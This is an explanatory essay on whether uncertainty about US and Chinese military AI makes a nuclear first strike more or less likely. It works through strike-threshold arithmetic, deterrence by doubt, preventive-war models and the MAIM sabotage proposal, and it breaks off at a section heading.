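# Uncertainty about military AI, first strikes, and whether two rivals could verify limits

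## What a first strike is, and why AI strength is hard to count

The United States and China both keep nuclear weapons where an enemy should struggle to destroy them. Some are in buried silos, and others are carried on submarines and, in China's case, on large trucks. This works as long as each government believes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Military artificial intelligence casts doubt on that belief. American planners now have to judge whether Chinese AI systems, which Americans mostly cannot examine, could detect a submarine from faint traces in sensor data or break into the network a president would use to order a launch. Chinese planners have the same problem with American systems, and they have fewer weapons to retaliate with.

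Analysts disagree about whether this ignorance makes an attack more or less likely, and about whether an agreement that let each side check the other would help.

### What a first strike has to achieve

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of a rival's force that the rival cannot retaliate with unacceptable damage. A state that could still retaliate that severely after being hit has a second-strike capability. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani listed three ways to take that capability away. An attacker could find and destroy the weapons, build missile defences that stop whatever survives, or disable nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use.

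No state has ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, attributes this to the near-certainty such an attack requires, since a single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Some strategists require less certainty. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, described a "damage limitation" school, long reflected in US policy, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How much damage is unacceptable is therefore a political judgment, and two leaders with the same intelligence report could make it differently.

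A state may strike preemptively because it believes its rival is about to attack, or preventively because it expects the rival to be stronger later. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype of preemption and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility as a classic case of prevention. A state needs some sign of a coming attack to strike preemptively, but it can strike preventively on the basis of a forecast alone, and there are many forecasts about AI.

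A situation in which nobody feels such pressure is usually called strategic stability, though people use the term loosely. Some mean only that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Others mean the absence of war between nuclear states, or even generally harmonious relations. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues for a narrow definition: a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This covers launches and slower reactions, such as dispersing missiles or building more of them, whether the fear behind them is justified or mistaken. Chinese writers have doubted that the concept fits their country's relationship with the United States, because much of their literature treats balance and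 symmetry as part of stability, and American and Chinese power were not symmetrical.

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described the best-known route to instability, a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in which each side may strike because it fears that the other, out of the same fear, is about to. As Acton stresses, Schelling never thought weapons alone would start a war. His mechanism matters once relations are already close to breaking down.

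### What AI might add

Four capabilities are at issue:

- **Finding hidden forces.** AI could combine sonar, satellite radar and magnetic readings to locate submarines and mobile launchers.
- **Cyber attack.** AI could find and exploit flaws in command networks, blinding a rival's warning systems or delaying its orders.
- **Missile defence.** AI could help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys.
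- **Faster weapons research.** AI could bring forward any of these, or produce a weapon that nobody has planned for.

How far physics and countermeasures would let any of them go is disputed. Research is the hardest to bound. The paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A decade would then bring a century of progress. When the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, sensors would already be fifty years ahead of those expected at the end of the submarine's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but a defence planner has no good way to rule it out.

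### Why nobody can count it

Cold War analysts could start by counting weapons. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) examined the postures of American and Soviet offensive forces and found that the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals, and that cutting numbers alone could make a first strike more tempting. Counts were therefore never enough, but analysts knew what to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

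AI strength is hard to count partly because software is easy to copy. A second missile takes nearly as much steel and labour to build as the first, but a trained AI model is a file. A state with one copy can have a thousand as soon as it has the chips to run them, with no change visible to a satellite.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes from physical chips. Most of them sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so a rival can estimate how much compute a country has. But the rival cannot tell from outside what the workload is, meaning the job that the chips are running. The same data centre could answer customers' questions in the morning and analyse sonar recordings at night. Civilian firms also pay for most compute. Pruet and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at over $100 billion in 2024, with the biggest data-centre builders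 spending several times that in 2025. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. A careful count of chips would therefore put an upper bound on the military's AI workload but reveal very little about what that workload is.

The strongest models may also be unreleased. A company can hold a model back for months, and a military never has to publish one. Research results are even easier to hide. Pruet and colleagues write that it may be essentially impossible for an adversary to detect an advance made inside a small data centre. They note that British signals intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, and kept it secret for years before anyone described it publicly.

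Even the owner of a model may not know its strength. A model can do many tasks with a lot of computing time that it fails at with little, so a test result holds only for the amount of computing time used in the test. A spy who stole a rival's best model would still have to work out what it could do when run on a national stock of chips. A strong model may also add little if the armed forces cannot use it well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well institutions assimilate it.

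Some uses of AI are easier to see than others. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if a state fills the ocean with sensors or builds a vast missile shield, rivals will notice and have time to respond. They may never learn that it has become much better at reading the satellite images and intercepts it already collects. That is a concern because AI is known to do well at sifting large amounts of existing data, which is also how a state would hunt for mobile launchers.

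Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would help a little. One is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. The other is how long it takes a government to bring computing power online after deciding to requisition it. Both measure only potential, so a rival could know them exactly and still not know whether anyone had trained a model to track its submarines.

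### Three different unknowns

"Uncertainty about the rival's AI" runs together three questions that have different answers and different remedies:

- What can the rival do now?
- What will it be able to do soon?
- What does it intend?

Capability uncertainty covers the rival's present and near-future abilities. It does not cover the rival's intentions.

RAND traces doubt about whether an enemy will attack to two sources, imperfect intelligence and a future that is not yet determined. Better spying can reduce doubt about what a rival has today. It helps much less with what the rival will have next year, because the rival's own engineers do not know what their next model will be able to do. Intentions are also hard to judge, since analysts can deduce only so much about them from visible objects and movements. RAND notes that even conspicuous preparations may turn out to be a feint or a defensive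 measure. With AI, there may be no conspicuous preparations for analysts to see.

Beliefs about military AI can do damage whether or not they are true. Loss suggested in 2019 that rivals' perceptions of American military AI might matter more than what the systems could do, an argument that does not depend on how good the systems were at the time. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments looking at the same technology may disagree about who is ahead, so both could enter a war expecting to win.

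### Showing, checking and reassuring

Governments have several ways to reduce these unknowns, and they are easy to confuse. Transparency means showing a rival information about one's forces, whether or not the rival can check it. When China parades missile launchers through Beijing, foreign analysts learn what the launchers look like, but not how many there are or where they go next. Even this limited openness carries a risk, because pictures of the launchers could help train a system to hunt for them, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

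Verification means checking, through inspections, sensors or data, that a rival is keeping an agreement. A state can do some of this from outside the rival's territory with its own satellites and sensors, which treaty negotiators call national technical means. Verification is mainly meant to guard against breakout, in which one side leaves an agreement or secretly breaks it to gain a decisive lead before the other can respond.

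A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or an advance notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) is a modest example. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France agreed on common definitions to increase mutual understanding and confidence, and stated that the document has no legal status and commits nobody. The glossary defines "de-target" as a measure under which states do not aim missiles at any country's territory in peacetime. Such a promise may calm people, but the other side cannot readily confirm it. The same is true of the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

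Each tool suits some unknowns better than others. Inspectors in a data centre might learn something about what a rival can do now, and a limit on compute might slow its progress in the near future. A hotline is more useful for learning what the rival's leaders want, which neither inspections nor compute limits would reveal.

### The strike calculation

A simple calculation helps to show what all this uncertainty acts on. Suppose a government is choosing between striking and waiting. Let q be the chance that a strike prevents unacceptable retaliation, B the gain if it does, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. Let W be the value of waiting, which can be negative if the government expects waiting to go badly. Attack pays when

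qB − (1 − q)D > W

Collecting the terms in q gives q(B + D) > W + D. The strike threshold, the confidence in success above which attacking looks better than waiting, is therefore

q* = (W + D) / (B + D)

In a baseline case, success brings a modest gain (B = 10), failure does a hundred times as much harm (D = 1,000), and waiting leaves things as they are (W = 0). Then q* = 1,000/1,010, or 0.990, so the government would need to be 99% sure of success. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With other numbers, the threshold is still close to certainty if retaliation would be far worse than victory would be good and waiting is tolerable. Even if D is only 100, as a believer in damage limitation might assume, the threshold is 0.909.

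The calculation derives from one in Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), written at RAND. In his account, deterrence holds as long as waiting is worth more to the rival than striking. But he used q for a different quantity, the probability that one state assigns to the other striking. He worked out how high that probability could go before striking looked better than waiting, and called this level the "critical risk".

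In the calculation above, W depends on Ellsberg's expectation, the probability r that a side assigns to its rival striking first. If peace is worth 0 and suffering the rival's first strike is worth −1,000, then W = −1,000r. If that side sees a one-in-ten chance of attack, W is −100 and the threshold drops from 0.990 to 0.891.

Ellsberg used his version to show how a new weapon can make its owner less safe. Exposed, slow-firing American missiles in Europe would add little to retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them without warning, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then need less evidence of a coming attack before deciding to strike first. An AI system that finds the other side's launchers but doesn't protect one's own would have much the same effect. Ellsberg thought of the framework as "a machine for asking useful questions"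 and warned against expecting answers from it.

Uncertainty about a rival's AI can enter this calculation in two places. First, it can lower q, the strike's chance of success. Suppose planners put q at 0.995, just above the baseline threshold, and then somebody asks whether the rival's AI has fooled them with decoys. If there is a 2% chance that it has, and the strike would then have even odds of success, q falls to 0.985 and striking is no longer worthwhile. The planners can't easily remove this doubt, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. But the doubt won't restrain a leader who accepts the 0.995 estimate without question.

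It can also lower W. A government that cannot rule out a sudden jump in its rival's AI has reason to think that waiting will go badly. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike preemptively if it believes it has time to respond, and that uncertainty about an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. If W falls to −100, the threshold falls to 0.891, and the doubtful strike at 0.985 becomes the better choice.

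A hidden data centre can lower both q, which discourages a first strike, and W, which encourages one. Which effect is stronger depends largely on where q starts. If a realistic strike has only an even chance of success, W has to fall below −495 before attacking looks better than waiting. A government would have to already regard waiting as about half as bad as suffering full retaliation.

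## The view that uncertainty deters an attacker

A government that tries to disarm a nuclear rival gets one attempt and cannot rehearse against the real targets. If its detection software performs worse than expected, it may find out only when the rival retaliates. People who see uncertainty as a restraint therefore expect doubt about both sides' military AI to keep q, the chance that a strike succeeds, well below the 0.990 needed in the baseline case.

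### The precedent of the missile silos

The argument is older than AI. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system for its missiles, and American strategists came to fear a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet warheads could destroy most of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) redid the calculation from the attacker's point of view.

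If the weapons always worked, two warheads aimed at a silo would have an 86% chance of destroying it. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75% reliability more plausible, which lowered the chance to 72%. A Soviet planner also faced other uncertainties. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres and many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, so accuracy might be 10% worse than the tests suggested. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so the silos might be 20% harder than expected. Debris from the first warheads could destroy the ones behind them. Any one of these problems would lower the chance of destroying a silo by four to seven percentage points. If they all occurred, and the weapons were also weaker and less reliable than planned, the strike would destroy only 45% of the silos.

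American planners had been trying to work out how bad a Soviet attack might be, so when they were unsure how well Soviet weapons would work, they assumed the weapons would work well. A Soviet planner would have had to consider how badly the attack might go, and therefore to assume the same weapons would work poorly.

Some errors average out over a large attack. If 2,000 warheads each miss by an independent random amount, the overall result is fairly predictable. But a mistake in the attacker's model of the Earth's gravity would push every missile from one field off course in the same direction. For errors like that, Bunn and Tsipis wrote, the attack provides "only a single trial". AI could well add more errors of this kind. If one model interprets the sonar data for a whole ocean, a rival that learns to fool it in one place may be able to fool it throughout that ocean.

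### Twelve submarines

Suppose the rival has twelve missile submarines at sea, and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of getting all twelve is

0.95¹² = 0.54

So a system that catches each boat 95% of the time has only slightly better than even odds of catching all twelve. To have a 99% chance of catching them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/12), or about 99.92%, per boat, which is roughly one miss in 1,200 attempts.

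A real planner would not know the figure per boat. Say the attacker's experts are evenly split. Half the weight of opinion is behind "our detection works at 0.999", and the other half is behind "the rival has found a way to confuse it, and it works at 0.5". If the optimists are right, the chance of total success is 0.999¹², or 0.988. If the pessimists are right, it is 0.5¹², or 0.0002. Averaging the two gives

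q = ½(0.988) + ½(0.0002) = 0.49

That is far below 0.990. Even someone who believes in damage limitation, with a threshold of 0.909, would have to be about 92% sure that the optimists were right.

Better sensors would barely help this attacker, because raising the optimists' figure from 0.999 to 1 moves q only from 0.49 to 0.50. The attacker needs evidence about which group of experts is right, and the rival controls much of that evidence. Nikita Lalwani raised the problem with 80,000 Hours by asking whether a president would believe staff who told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

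Doubt can raise q as well as lower it. An attacker that was sure its detection worked at only 0.5 would have almost no chance of success. If it then thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a new AI system worked at 0.999, q would rise from almost zero to about 0.10. Uncertainty moves both high and low values of q towards the middle. As long as waiting is tolerable, the threshold stays close to 1, so a government with a middling q still prefers to wait.

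### AI on the side that hides

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, thinks better AI will create new doubts for an attacker, though it might also clear up existing ones. He argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could change deterrence a great deal even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons why Geist doubts that computers can lift the fog of war. The first is that the data may be false, because sensors break and enemies plant misleading reports. An analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust in order to decide which readings to ignore, and more readings of the same uncertain quality cannot supply that theory. The second reason comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could have produced a given set of sensor readings. Each new sensor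 rules some of them out but also adds to the work of reconciling the readings. That work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power, so the answer may arrive too late to be useful, after the launchers have moved.

The computing argument is the weaker one. Lin points out that it holds for the worst case, and ordinary cases may be manageable. Approximate answers also take far less computation. A nearly correct list of targets would be enough for most commanders, but not for one who must hit all twelve submarines.

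The argument from deception does not depend on computers being too slow. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, started with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. People were using these networks to make photographs of imaginary faces, and Geist and Blumenthal thought armed forces could adapt them to make false sensor signatures of military targets, or to fill an area with readings too strange for software or analysts to interpret. They called the automated planners of such deceptions "fog of war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, stresses that these would be whole systems, combining AI-made fakes with false signals and radar deception.

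The hiding side has a built-in advantage here. A navy can record its own submarines as often as it likes, build decoys to match, and test them against a simulated attack. The searching side has to learn from whatever data it manages to collect, some of which may have been planted to mislead it. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those too by adding artificial quirks to its real signals. Lin adds that defenders have usually responded to new threats. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began flying low, jamming the radar, and dropping strips of chaff to confuse it.

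The advantage is limited because a navy knows less about its rival's sensors than about its own boats. It can't design a decoy for a detection method it has never heard of, and if AI speeds up research enough, the method could be in use before any countermeasure is ready. Geist and Blumenthal also expected a world full of deception to be "more jittery". States would know they were missing something, and would suspect that even sincere attempts at openness were staged.

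### Deterring by leaving the arsenal unclear

A state can also deter by leaving others unsure what it has. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analysed this with a game between a big power, known to be armed, and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. They had in mind cases such as Saddam Hussein's refusal to clear up doubts about weapons that Iraq no longer had. The game runs as follows:

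1. Each side privately learns its own type. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that wants to attack in any case, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. The small power is either normal or "crazy", which here means more likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists.
2. The big power may send a message, which costs nothing and binds it to nothing.
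3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The programme may fail, and only the small power sees the result.
4. The small power decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

If an opportunist always finds out whether the small power has weapons, it attacks whenever the small power has none. The small power therefore always tries to get weapons.

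Without inspections, the opportunist has to guess. Leave the crazy type aside for a moment. Let a be the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed opponent, c the extra cost if the opponent turns out to be armed, and p the chance that it is. Attacking pays only if

a > pc

With c = 100 and p = 0.3, a leader attacks only if he would gain more than 30. A leader who would gain 20 holds back, although he would have attacked a country that he knew to be unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". A leader who would gain 50 attacks, and if the small power is armed he ends up 50 worse off. He would not have attacked if he had seen the weapons. Ambiguity therefore protects an unarmed small power when the attacker has little to gain, but it exposes an armed one to attackers with more to gain. Baliga and Sjöström found that the small power could end up better or worse off.

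In the model, an armed small power may keep its weapons secret, because the big power could take a display of them as a sign that it is facing the crazy type, and attack for that reason.

The main result is that doubt gives a normal small power less reason to buy weapons, because it already provides some protection. When weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, this effect is large enough that every type of big power does better without inspections. When they are cheap, the small power will probably arm in any case, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. When they are expensive enough, a normal small power stays unarmed even if inspections would reveal this, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. Messages matter when weapons are cheap, because the opportunists keenest to know can then send a tough message that works as a demand for inspections.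 The small power responds by trying to arm and then showing what it has. Doubt deters an attack only if the small power sometimes arms, since otherwise p would be zero.

The uncertainty between the United States and China is about how well each could hide its forces and keep control of them under attack. By the same logic, if China were unsure that its decoys fooled American sensors, it would do best to keep quiet about them. But Baliga and Sjöström's small power never strikes first, and their big power loses nothing by leaving an unarmed opponent alone. Neither is true of two nuclear rivals that fear each other's next AI model. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, comes a little closer to their situation. It describes a state with two adversaries, one that would attack if the state were weak and another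 that would attack preemptively if the state were growing strong, and derives conditions under which the state does best to stay ambiguous. A single nuclear rival might be tempted to attack in either case.

### Does AI have to destabilise?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) questions the assumption, made in many studies of AI and nuclear weapons, that uncertainty will push states towards dangerous choices. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, notes that many of the alarming scenarios require governments to act against their own obvious interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so the risks of AI could make both more careful about where they use it.

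Horowitz applies this to the hunt for mobile missile launchers. After finding a launcher, the attacker has to pass its location to a weapon and fire it, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. The attacker has to do this for every launcher at once, across a large country, while the rival is trying to hide them. Because so much could go wrong, he thinks an attacker is "likely to think twice".

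He doesn't claim to have settled the matter, because he finds logical arguments on both sides and there is little evidence, as armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems. His scepticism about tracking also depends on how quickly algorithms, batteries and communications improve. He accepts that the danger to retaliatory forces grows if these technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

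### When the attacker feels no doubt

Suppose an attacker's advisers all put the chance of detecting each submarine at 0.9995. Their estimate of q would then be 0.994, just over the threshold. If the true chance per submarine is 0.5, about six of the twelve will survive to retaliate, and the rival's decoys, though excellent, will not have deterred the attack.

This is a problem for Geist's argument, because a convincing decoy can leave an attacker confident and wrong, rather than unsure as nonsensical readings would. To deter its rival, the hider has to let it suspect that some targets are false without revealing which. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, makes the related point that deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives. She expects deterrence to fail more often when information is incomplete, and she thinks secrecy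 makes AI capabilities especially hard to signal.

Horowitz gives reasons to expect overconfidence. He writes that people overestimate many technologies at first, then trust them too little, and judge them more accurately with experience. In the first stage, he warns, armed forces might believe that AI gives them a surveillance advantage and take more chances in a crisis. He cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

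The reply is that a disarming strike requires many people to cooperate, some of whom have seen the equipment fail. Horowitz points out that modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and that the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption by the US military. This offers some protection, but less than the submarine arithmetic suggests, because it depends on sceptics taking part in the decision and on the leader listening to them.

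Simulations could make overconfidence worse. Horowitz observes that a system for detecting nuclear attacks has to train on simulated data, because there is no large record of real attacks. Planners of a disarming strike have even less evidence. They could simulate the strike ten thousand times and get a very precise success rate, but if the programmers did not know about a decoy, it would be missing from every run. Calculations can mislead even about a state's own weapons. Bunn and Tsipis report that in the first three tests of a new warhead for the Minuteman III, the explosion was considerably weaker than its designers had predicted.

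A navy can do some rehearsal in peacetime, though, by following a rival's submarines and checking whether its software put them in the right place. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Years of successful tracking would give an attacker much better grounds for confidence than any simulation, but the attacker still would not know how the software performs against jammers and decoys that the rival has been saving for a war.

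A weakness of the submarine arithmetic is that it assumes the attacker finds each boat independently. If one AI model does all the searching, it may find all twelve or miss all twelve. With a 0.95 chance per boat and completely shared failures, the chance of finding all twelve is 0.95, compared with 0.54 if the searches are independent. That would be enough for the believer in damage limitation. The split between the experts shows the same effect. Their average figure per boat is about 0.75, which would give only a 3% chance of finding all twelve in independent searches, but q is 0.49 because the error is shared.

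So multiplying the chances as if they were independent overstates how hard the strike is. But even with shared failures, q can't exceed the chance of success against a single boat, so an attacker that needs 0.990 overall needs at least 0.990 against each one. Shared failures are also more destructive. When independent searches at 0.95 fail, only one submarine has escaped about three times in four, whereas a completely shared failure lets all twelve escape. A leader who is prepared to lose two cities but not twenty should find the shared failure harder to accept.

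The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missile defence could relax the need for a perfect strike. In the example with independent searches at 0.95, a shield that could stop everything from one surviving submarine would raise the chance of success from 0.54 to 0.88, and one that could stop everything from two would raise it to 0.98. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the shield would have to be very good. The attacker also could not test it against a real retaliation.

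Uncertainty would deter an attacker less if the attacker had a large enough technical lead. Bunn and Tsipis warned that their reassuring result might not last. If Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80% of the silos even with bad luck, because a weapon that is much better than it needs to be can perform 10 or 20% worse than expected and still work. An attack is also more likely to succeed against a small force. If an attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each submarine at sea, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.90 for two submarines and 0.54 for twelve. China has the smaller arsenal, so it can rely less on an attacker's doubts.

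## The view that uncertainty provokes an attack

The attacker whose experts disagreed about its submarine detection had a 0.49 chance of success, and it held back because waiting was tolerable. People who think uncertainty provokes attacks can accept that figure, but they doubt that waiting stays tolerable when a government cannot tell how strong its rival's AI will be next year.

In the strike calculation, r was the chance that the rival strikes first. Let it now also cover the chance that the rival's AI becomes strong enough to dictate terms, at the same loss of 1,000. W is still −1,000r, so the strike threshold is

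q* = (1,000 − 1,000r) / 1,010

At r = 0.2 the threshold is 0.79, and the attacker with q = 0.49 waits. At r = 0.6 the threshold falls to 0.40, and the same attacker strikes, even though it thinks the strike will probably fail. On average it expects to lose 505 by striking and 600 by waiting. The attacker switches from waiting to striking when r passes about 0.505.

An even chance of subjugation is a lot to believe, so those who hold this view need to explain how a government could come to believe it. The government might fear that its rival is about to attack, or fear what the rival will be able to do in a few years.

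### Reciprocal fear

Schelling used a burglary to explain the fear of imminent attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar can see that too.

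How much this fear grows depends on what each side thinks the other believes about its own chances. Suppose each of two governments knows its own q but not its rival's, which it thinks is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

1. If neither feared an attack, each would strike only with a q above 0.990.
2. About 1% of possible rivals have a q that high, so each government has to allow a 1% chance of being attacked.
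3. That lowers both thresholds to 0.980, and now about 2% of possible rivals would strike.
4. The 2% lowers the thresholds again, and so on.

Nothing stops the process. After about 70 rounds, each side puts the chance of attack at 50%, and eventually each would strike whatever its value of q.

Suppose both governments know that neither side's q can be above 0.9. If neither fears an attack, neither would strike, so the process never starts. Even if a scare made both sides see a 30% chance of attack, the same reasoning would lower their estimates to 23%, then 15%, then 7%, then zero.

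A great deal depends on whether the rival might be almost certain of success. The United States may hold back because it doubts its own detection software, but this reassures China only if Chinese leaders know about the doubt. They cannot tell how much American admirals trust the software, and they cannot rule out a secret breakthrough.

Real governments don't reason through seventy rounds, but they can reach the same outcome faster by misreading each other. Michael Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, helped to organise a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. He recounts in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) that the Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

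### A coming shift in power

A government may also fear a rival that has no current plan to attack. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger cannot commit to being generous later.

In a simple example, two states share something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war would settle the division permanently, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. One state is declining, so it would win a war this year with probability 0.7 but next year with a probability of only 0.3.

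1. By fighting now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
2. A war next year would bring it 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so next year the rising state need not offer it more than 20.
3. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state gets only 100 + 20 = 120 by keeping the peace.
4. It therefore fights now.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 100 this year and 35 next year. The declining state would get 135 instead of 130, and the rising state 65 instead of 50. But next year, the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 35.

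The size of the shift matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could count on 40 next year, for a total of 140, and it would not attack. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power were the common mechanism behind several causes of war that Fearon had listed separately.

If nuclear weapons raise the loss from a war from 10 to 1,000, the declining state would rather give up its whole share than fight. This is a good reason to think that ordinary economic decline won't make one nuclear power attack another. The mechanism applies between nuclear powers only if waiting could lead to a loss about as large as the war's. This could happen if, for example, the rival's AI might take away the declining state's ability to retaliate, which is the loss of 1,000 in the strike calculation.

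### When the programme is hidden

Fearon's declining state can see the shift in power coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied what happens when a state can cause such a shift by investing in weapons, but its rival cannot be sure whether it is investing.

If a state's rival can see everything, there is no war, because the state knows that arming would bring an attack and so doesn't arm. If the state can hide its weapons programme, it may gamble on finishing the weapons before anyone notices. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

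AI makes this worse because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose American analysts think there is a 40% chance that China is secretly building an AI system that would let it disarm the United States. If their agencies would detect such a project half the time and they find no trace of it, the chance falls to 25%. If the agencies would detect it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 37.5%. With r set to these values, the thresholds are 0.74 and 0.62 respectively. In both cases China may have no such project, but it has no easy way to show that.

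In Baliga and Sjöström's model of "deterrence by doubt", uncertainty deters an attack, but the big power loses nothing by waiting. Debs and Monteiro's attacker does lose by waiting if the opponent is building something. Which model fits the United States and China therefore depends on how much either government thinks it would lose by giving the other a few more years.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival's AI

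Most writing on preventive war and AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the risk of preventive war to argue against an American race for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Under those assumptions, a rival that saw the United States about to win would have a strong reason to attack.

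In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability. They proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or physically destroy the data centre. Because each state expects sabotage, none makes the bid.

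*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research group IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation that critics have tended to confuse with it. The prediction is that rivals will threaten or sabotage a state that gets too close to ASI, and the recommendation is that governments should make this standoff more stable. A reader can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation. The prediction alone, if correct, means an AI race could cause a war.

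Three RAND analysts criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of them restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr):

- **Neither side could carry out the threat.** Hundreds of AI-related targets lie in each country's homeland, and neither country can hit them all without nuclear weapons.
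- **Nobody knows when to act.** There is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war.
- **A fast enough racer escapes.** A state that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes can then prevent the attack.
- **Each side would watch the other with near paranoia.** The analysts feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

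The point about targets is a stronger objection to bombing than to hacking, which could damage a training run without destroying a building. But a saboteur might not know whether the hack had worked, or whether the rival had a copy of the model elsewhere. The point about timing is harder to answer. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM works only if AI projects are visible, so that the threat of attack alone deters them. RAND's analysts think the projects are closer to the hidden kind, which states attack on suspicion.

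Mazarr adds that MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation, whereas MAIM makes a standing threat to strike first the norm.

He also doubts that power will shift as suddenly as MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and discoveries to take years to become working equipment. That would be more like the fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in the example above. By his account, American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. If so, r is low in both capitals for now. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the pace. They think AI may already be in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because coding agents now do so much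 of the engineering work on AI.

### The years before anyone has it

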